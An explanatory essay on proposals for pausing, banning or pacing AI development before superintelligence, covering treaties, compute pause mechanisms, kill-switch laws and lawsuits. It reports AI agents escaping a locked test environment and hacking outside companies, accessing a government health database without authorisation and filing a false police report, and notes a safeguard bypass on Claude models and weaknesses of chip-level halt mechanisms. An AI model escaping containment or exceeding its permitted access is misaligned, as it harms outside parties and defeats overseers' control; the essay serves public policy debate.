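# Pausing before superintelligence: proposals for a decision point, staged limits and early public debate

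## What a decision point before superintelligence means

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and nobody has built it. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, politicians and AI company employees have argued that society should have a chance to decide whether development should continue before anyone does. They want a decision point, meaning a moment when stopping is still possible, whether it is fixed in advance or recognised when it comes. They disagree about almost everything else, including who should decide.

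The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. Under an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, US federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In US government documents, the phrase may now refer to software as simple as a spam filter. People debating bans and pauses use the older, narrower meaning.

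Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, along with the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the argument concerns what these companies do with their own products. In automated AI research, AI systems design, test and train new AI systems. At the low end, a model writes the code for an experiment that a person thought up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls the high end a "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human team in the world without any AI.

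Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI. It requires a good deal of automated research, but a company could automate all of its research without causing runaway progress.

### Why a late decision might be no decision

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Research effort also depends on computing power for experiments. Progress accelerates, even with a fixed stock of chips, if each trip round the loop brings a bigger gain than the last, and levels off if the gains shrink.

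The fear of deciding too late comes from the possibility that progress accelerates, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company makes in six months the progress that used to take it a year, and each further step of the same size takes half as long as the one before. The next step takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and all the steps together fit within a year, however many there are. The European Union needed more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence before starting to legislate would finish long after the development it meant to decide on.

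No real process keeps halving for ever. Experiments need computing power, and once that becomes the scarce input, extra AI labour adds little. Davidson considers such a bottleneck still plausible and a runaway process far from inevitable. But the case for deciding early requires only a fair chance that the loop speeds up and some reason to think that governments would notice late.

Legislators might well be late to notice a decision point, because the companies hold the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is respectable, but legislators still can't check the conclusion.

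Stopping after a system has been trained may also not undo anything. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, Chinese spies could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

### Ban, pause, pacing, option to halt

People confuse four terms in this debate. A ban prohibits a specified class of system until someone lifts it. A pause halts development temporarily. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The option to halt is the technical, legal and diplomatic means to stop development, which governments and companies build before anyone decides to use them.

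We can apply each proposal to the same imaginary training run. A company plans to start the run on 1 March 2027 and use 10^27 arithmetic operations. This total, called training compute, is the usual measure of a run's size. The company hopes the resulting model will take over most of its research.

Suppose a company plans to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations on 1 March. Under a ban on superintelligence, someone has to judge whether the model would count as superintelligence. If it would, the run can't start until the ban ends, whether that takes two years or forty. Otherwise, it starts as planned. A six-month pause on every run above 10^26 operations requires no such judgment, and the company can start on 1 September. With pacing, the run starts in March but takes longer, because the company must stop at intervals while outside evaluators test the partly trained model, and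 must fix any problems they find before continuing. With only an option to halt in place, the run starts and ends on schedule, but inspectors know where the chips are and an official has the legal power to order a stop.

A ban with conditions for lifting it can look much like a long pause, since both halt development and both may end. They differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under the ban, development stays halted until somebody shows that the conditions hold, while a pause with an end date expires unless somebody extends it.

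A proposal's name is a poor guide to which of the four it offers. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, which is an option to halt, or at least to slow. The month before, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, which is also an option. It was the first frontier company to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports this option while opposing a pause itself. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible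 and undesirable", adding that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of 2026

The public argument over a pause began in earnest in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, about a week earlier. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They cited the risks of AI-written propaganda, job losses and a loss of control over civilisation. They also wanted independent audits before training and government tracking of large pools of computing power. Since nobody could measure how powerful a model would be before training it, the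 institute suggested using training compute as a proxy.

More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped found modern AI; Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Elon Musk.

No laboratory paused. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A year after the letter, the institute observed that companies had instead invested heavily in infrastructure for ever larger models.

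The letter drew criticism from opposite directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, thought six months was absurdly short because making such systems safe might take several decades. He wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, and others objected that the letter focused on science fiction instead of present harms. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. The letter did get governments to pay attention, which may be its main achievement.

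Amodei now thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because people could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones available then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks slowing down makes sense today.

The main later proposals are these.

| Date | Proposer | Request |
|---|---|---|
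| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, *Statement on Superintelligence* | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public buy-in |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic | Create a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing |
| 28 July 2026 | Employees of frontier AI companies | US government help in building the tools for a slowdown |
| September 2026 | Alex Sobel, British MP | Prohibit the development of superintelligence in UK law |
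| September 2026 | Amodei | Slow capability growth through evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democracies, then worldwide |
| September 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban superintelligence in US law |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and six technology companies | Voluntary controls and audits, with no slowdown |
| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Pause or substantially slow the frontier, ideally an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement |
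| November 2026 | Amodei | Pass laws on testing and auditing, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement |

The White House accord of 29 September differs from the other entries in the table but is included because it is the US government's answer to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord, which the president called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and oversight by an independent committee of each company's board, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Basu summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. No government has enacted a ban.

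### How much AI research AI does now

The requests cluster in 2026, and Axios traces the push for a slowdown partly to three disclosures by AI companies. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Anthropic has also said that Claude now writes more than 80% of the company's code.

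Writing code is only part of research. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company gave March 2028 as its target for a full automated researcher and said that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. According to its November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and manage 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

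METR's tests suggest a similar unevenness. The length of task that frontier models can complete had been doubling about every four months, and METR's November update still found exponential gains in some abilities. But when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models do best where a computer can check the answer, which is not the case when choosing a research direction.

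METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even a doubling may require an enormous amount of automation. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

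On this account, capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, all the extra speed has to come from better methods, so they must improve two to three times as fast as they used to. Finding them takes labour, L, and computing power for experiments, E. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of L × E. If E grows as it did before, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed, which brings the estimate for today to around ten times the labour. When asked informally, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement is suggestive, though the first estimate comes from a very simple model and the second from people's impressions of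 their own productivity.

METR's report was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts don't match how AI performs in the workplace. He compared the task lengths that benchmark trends imply for given models with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the implied lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His data include little from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both findings could be right.

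### Where the positions part

People with similar forecasts can still disagree about whether to pause. Amodei believes that recursive self-improvement is already starting, and Lifland and colleagues more or less agree, but he wants speed limits while they would ideally like a pause. The difference comes from their judgments about whether rivals, above all China, would stop too, and whether anyone could tell if they hadn't.

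People also disagree about the trigger, the measurement or event that would show the moment had come. Training compute is easy to count but becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve. Capability is closer to what people fear, but it is getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. An early decision rests on guesses about systems that don't exist yet, and a late one may come after AI systems are already improving themselves. Anyone who favours a halt also has to explain what researchers would do with the time and what would allow development to start again.

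Someone also has to make the decision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's argument that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. This raises the question of whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The alternatives are governments, which may act slowly or side with the companies, and the public, whom almost no one has yet consulted through a binding process.

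## The case for a ban that is lifted only with consensus and consent

The Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would not be lifted before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will proceed safely and controllably. The early signers included Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and five Nobel laureates (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

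The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop at once. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the new request as letting companies keep building ordinary AI and requiring them to stop only when a project had a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. In 2025 many people could sign it assuming that such projects were far off. If fully automated AI research arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, the request affects projects that companies are already planning.

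### Putting the burden on the builder

In the United States, an AI company needs no federal permission to train a more capable model. Anyone who wants to stop the company has to show, before the model exists, that it will be dangerous, and the company holds most of the evidence. Under the Statement, the company would first have to make the case that the model is safe, and it couldn't build the model if scientists remained divided.

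Drug regulation already works roughly this way. A manufacturer can't sell a new drug until trial results have satisfied a regulator, even if nobody has shown the drug to be harmful. Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, accordingly described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, given that the developers see a significant chance of human extinction, and not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

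Supporters put the burden of proof on the builder because a mistaken ban is much easier to correct than a mistaken decision to build. If the world bans a superintelligence that would have been safe, people lose its benefits until the ban is lifted, perhaps including cures that come too late for some of them. If the world builds a superintelligence that it can't control, it may not get a second attempt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments regulate nuclear plants strictly over risks hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

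These figures are opinions, and nobody knows how to measure the real probability. The argument would work about as well at 2%. But it also depends on two other claims: that a ban could hold and that waiting would lower the risk.

The demand for public buy-in has a separate justification, which would hold even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence could be built safely. One signer argued in *The perpetual technological cage* that unless superintelligence is developed under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. An obedient superintelligence could still put most people out of work or give its owners power over everybody else, and whether to accept that is not really a question for computer scientists.

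### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a full treaty to show what a prohibition could look like in practice, with the United States and China leading a coalition that other states would join. They call the treaty's numbers best guesses.

| Activity | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | None above 10^24 operations |
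| Further training of a model older than the treaty | None above 10^23 operations |
| Smaller training runs | Inspectors must approve any above 10^22 operations |
| Owning AI chips | Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents must sit in declared, monitored facilities |

An H100 is an Nvidia chip that was common in AI data centres in 2025, when 16 of them cost about $500,000. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The run of 10^27 operations imagined earlier would take them about 2,000 years. A small laboratory could therefore do modest work unsupervised, but a dangerous run would need a cluster that inspectors were watching. Countries would have 120 days to find and declare their clusters.

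For a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the company would submit its code and data in advance and could use only techniques from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing.

The proposed ceiling of 10^24 training operations is below the existing frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by then. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another as large. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because better methods yield more capable models from the same amount of computation each year.

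Scher and colleagues would restrict research for the same reason, though they concede that doing so is "normally a bad idea". Researchers could no longer look for better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, or more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. Governments would enforce this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff.

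A state that broke the rules would face sanctions first. As a last resort, any member could sabotage that state's AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and could do the same to a state that had never signed. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if it gave up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

### Why the halt might last decades

No government is ready to sign this treaty, so Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical route in six stages. In the first, the United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin efforts to track chips. In the second, they exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods, and in the fourth the treaty takes effect. The fifth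 stage is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth the world builds it.

The route fits poorly with Scher and colleagues' own sense of urgency. They warn that delay spreads chips to more places and makes secret facilities more likely, yet the route's first three stages don't cap anyone's training.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially decades, because alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, is difficult. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, but they can't tell from those numbers what goals it has. Companies still fail at easier tasks, such as stopping their models from lying to users. Nobody knows how long a solution would take, and governments can shorten a treaty built for decades more easily than they can extend one that expires after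 five years. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. They add that governments would also need time to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.

A common reply is that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues respond that an AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on automated research, but it doesn't rule out a level of capability in between that is both safe and useful.

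The treaty mainly restricts training because, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which calls for more invasive monitoring. By October 2026, METR was attributing most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so the treaty would probably now need the controls that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

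### Closing the gates but keeping the tools

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, would stop sooner. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes closing the "gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence. It defines AGI by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program is intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but only drives, and a chatbot that waits for questions is general but not very autonomous. Aguirre would let people keep improving such systems, which he calls Tool AI, but would prohibit systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the best humans.

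Aguirre proposes four measures. Governments would track the computing power used for AI and cap both the amount used to train a model and how fast anyone may run it. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence. The most capable systems would need safety guarantees before development. In his closing chapter, *The choice before us*, he leaves open the option of going further after strong guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue".

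Aguirre offers tool AI as an answer to people who fear losing new medicines and scientific discoveries. He thinks tools can deliver nearly all of what people want from AI, because most of it doesn't require a machine that acts autonomously. This is the most attractive part of the case for a ban, since it suggests that people would give up little. But companies now sell autonomy as a feature, and an assistant that can plan and carry out a week's work is worth more than one that waits for each instruction. The kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent may also exist already. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman is right, Aguirre's proposal means withdrawing products from the market.

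### Sanders's bill and the California lawsuit

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, brought the idea of a ban into American politics. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. It would last until Congress passed AI legislation that expressly ended it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, so it would stay in place if Congress did not act.

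On 10 August Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking them to pause and quoting their companies' own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling if its safety procedures fell behind, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk without adequate safeguards. Sanders argued that the conditions for a pause had been met, because all three companies had reported models escaping their control.

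On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The permanent ban goes further than the Statement, which sets conditions for permission to build superintelligence.

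Four nonprofits went to court instead. On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) opens with the July escape of OpenAI's agents, then describes other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

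Nonprofits suing five leading AI developers claim that recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence are unlawful, among other practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims as of the day after the filing. A victory would halt the five developers without waiting for Congress, but every other company could continue. It would also rest on a judge's reading of a business statute rather than on scientific consensus or public consent.

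### Who would judge the consensus?

The Statement doesn't say who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has consented. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that any concrete version would be much less pleasant to sign. He told the signers he would have stayed silent if they had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He worried about the demand for proof of safety first, because he couldn't see how the research needed to provide that proof could go ahead under a prohibition. The drug analogy also fails here, because nobody can test a superintelligence on a small scale the way a regulator can test a medicine on a few hundred volunteers.

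Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz dropped the demand for proof and asked only that developers reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with other technologies. That makes the demand reasonable, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. One of his readers complained that no technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions. Supporters can answer that none of those technologies could have killed everyone, but they would then be accepting that the ban might never end.

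In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council would govern the treaty and judge whether its limits should change. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Scientists would advise through a technical body, whose decisions either country could overrule. The draft requires no vote, referendum or other test of public opinion before the limits change. Governments could add one at home, but the draft itself requires only the consent of the American and Chinese governments.

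### Can a law define superintelligence?

Supporters of a ban don't agree on what they would ban. The Statement's preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin, announcing the same Statement, wrote "most cognitive tasks", a threshold that a system might reach years earlier. The summary of Sanders and Casar's bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that probably includes models already on sale. According to the same summary, a new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so the definition could determine which systems are destroyed.

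Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, and the treaty doesn't require them to. Instead, it presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly but, like the institute in 2023, settled for training compute as a proxy.

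I think this answers the charge of vagueness, since inspectors can count operations and chips.

However, the limits also restrict harmless projects. A hospital consortium that wanted to train a large diagnostic model would need a special exemption, which the United States or China could veto.

### Two countries with vetoes

Ball's other objection was that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Mowshowitz relays the reply that countries already ban unsafe technologies without any such body. The draft treaty would create no world government, but it would give the United States and China lasting control over everyone else's AI. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them, and countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. The Council would act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block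 a surprise inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its spies.

The treaty would freeze some of the gaps between the United States and China and erase others. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI. China would have to stop improving its AI chips while its industry was still behind, and would need American agreement to import chipmaking equipment.

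They reply that members could keep using existing AI under supervision, that the Council could admit more states, and that the alternative concentrates power far more. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to be in control. Aguirre goes further and argues that nobody would win the race, because a superintelligence would take power from whoever built it.

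Aguirre's argument persuades only people who already doubt that anyone could control such a system. A government that expects to control it sees a ban as giving up a decisive advantage, and will want strong evidence that its rival has done the same. A ban looks better to a country with no prospect of building superintelligence, because it would end a race that the country can't win but whose risks it shares. The treaty would, however, be run by the two countries most likely to win that race.

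## The case for building the ability to halt before deciding whether to use it

Dean Ball objected to the Statement on Superintelligence, but nine months later, by then working at OpenAI, he signed a different open letter. In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he wrote that he didn't know whether or when AI development would have to slow down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing it. People who disagree about whether to stop can agree, as Ball did, that stopping should be possible.

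In finance, an option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. People pay for options so they can see what happens before deciding whether to trade. A government with the ability to halt AI development could likewise wait for better evidence before deciding whether to use it. Without that ability, it might find convincing evidence of danger and have no way to halt development.

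*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) bases its argument on four premises. AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years. Nobody can predict what such systems will be able to do. Governments will have to oversee any technology with such large military uses. The institutions for overseeing it take years to build, so governments have to start before they need them. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should restrict AI very little for now and spend almost without limit on preparing. They think an international ban on frontier AI is a bad idea.

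*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the institute that drafted the treaty for a ban, starts from nearly the opposite view but also recommends preparing. It calls the ability to halt an "Off Switch" and argues that having one should be uncontroversial even among people who see no need for a halt.

The two camps would build somewhat different things, though. Winter and Bullock want reports from companies to the government, legal protection for whistleblowers, more testing of models, better-paid government experts and stronger security at AI companies. All of these would help a government know when to act. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, which a government would probably need to stop anything.

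### The July 2026 letter

The letter Ball signed, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that any company or country would lose too much by slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together did not exist.

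The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,293 by mid-September. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Among the big American developers, xAI was missing. An early count reprinted by Mowshowitz, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put the signers at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signers were a small part of the workforce but included many of the people who direct the research.

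In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that governments need largely the same equipment and inspectors to slow AI development as to stop it, because in both cases they have to know who is training what.

The signers named no threshold or trigger, and did not propose who should decide, how much development should slow or when the tools should be ready. Leaving these questions open helped people with very different aims to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing a stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

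### Finding the chips and stopping them

A government that wants to halt large training runs first has to know where the AI chips are. A few factories make nearly all of them, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes the chips easier to find. Barnett would keep them concentrated by discouraging direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power over the internet instead. Governments would also search for existing stockpiles and require new chips to report their location.

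*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", the most detailed design for the next step, stopping the chips. The design combines controls inside the chips, records of where chips go, and laws on who may make or buy them. Manufacturers would give every powerful chip a unique identifier and log each sale and transfer in a global registry. Cloud companies would check the identity and purpose of anyone renting a lot of computing power, as banks check their customers. Governments would license exports and could cap how many chips factories make, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs.

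Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the Pause Button to a tax system, in which legislators set the rates, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. Similarly, regulators would set a limit on training, the hardware would block most violations as they happened, and inspectors would look for the rest. They describe several ways the hardware could block violations.

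| Mechanism | Effect | Time to develop, as estimated in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops or slows down when it has used up its allowance of operations, until its owner gets a new licence | Within a year | Owners might forge licences or alter the chip's built-in software |
| Limits on networking | Chips can't exchange data fast enough to train one large model together | Less than a year | Newer training methods need far less communication |
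| Sealed hardware with a cap on operations | A supervising processor counts the operations and blocks the chip at the limit | Several years | A developer might split one run into many small ones |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt the trained model, so nobody can use it elsewhere without a key | One to five years | The developer can still use the model internally |

Offline licensing comes closest to a literal button. On 100,000 H100 chips, the run of 10^27 operations imagined earlier would take about 116 days. If each licence covers 30 days of work, the company has to renew three times. A regulator who refuses the second renewal stops the run on day 60, about halfway through, without sending anyone to the data centre. The chips don't need an internet connection, since someone can deliver a licence by hand.

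No government could use most of these measures today. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded their technical readiness. It found no technical hurdles to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or installing controls there, but restrictions built into the chips themselves still had no working prototypes. On that assessment, even the one-year estimate for offline licensing looks optimistic.

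A government forced to act soon would therefore have to use blunter methods, such as cutting the power to whole data centres, which would also shut down AI services that hospitals and businesses depend on. Finer controls would stop training while letting those services continue, so building them early would make a later halt less disruptive.

### Legal power and a tested procedure

The United States has already forced a company to withdraw AI models, but it used a law written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone showed how to bypass their safeguards. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training a filter to block the bypass, the company restored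 access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

The order restricted exports of two finished models and did not address the training of their successors. An executive order signed a week earlier had stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI development.

Members of Congress have proposed clearer powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability on a system that can cause catastrophic harm (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let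 Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By early October, Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI.

Even if there is a legal power to halt and a working switch, someone still has to use them. Perez illustrates this with an escalator accident near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, but none pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

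An AI emergency would be much harder to recognise. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Officials facing something similar might have to decide what to shut down before they knew whose system was responsible.

A halting procedure has to specify in advance who may order a stop, what evidence they need, what to switch off and in what order, and how to restart. Existing rules rarely cover all this. Perez examined forty laws and other AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when operation could resume. Officials and companies would also need to rehearse the procedure,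 since a first attempt during a crisis would probably go badly.

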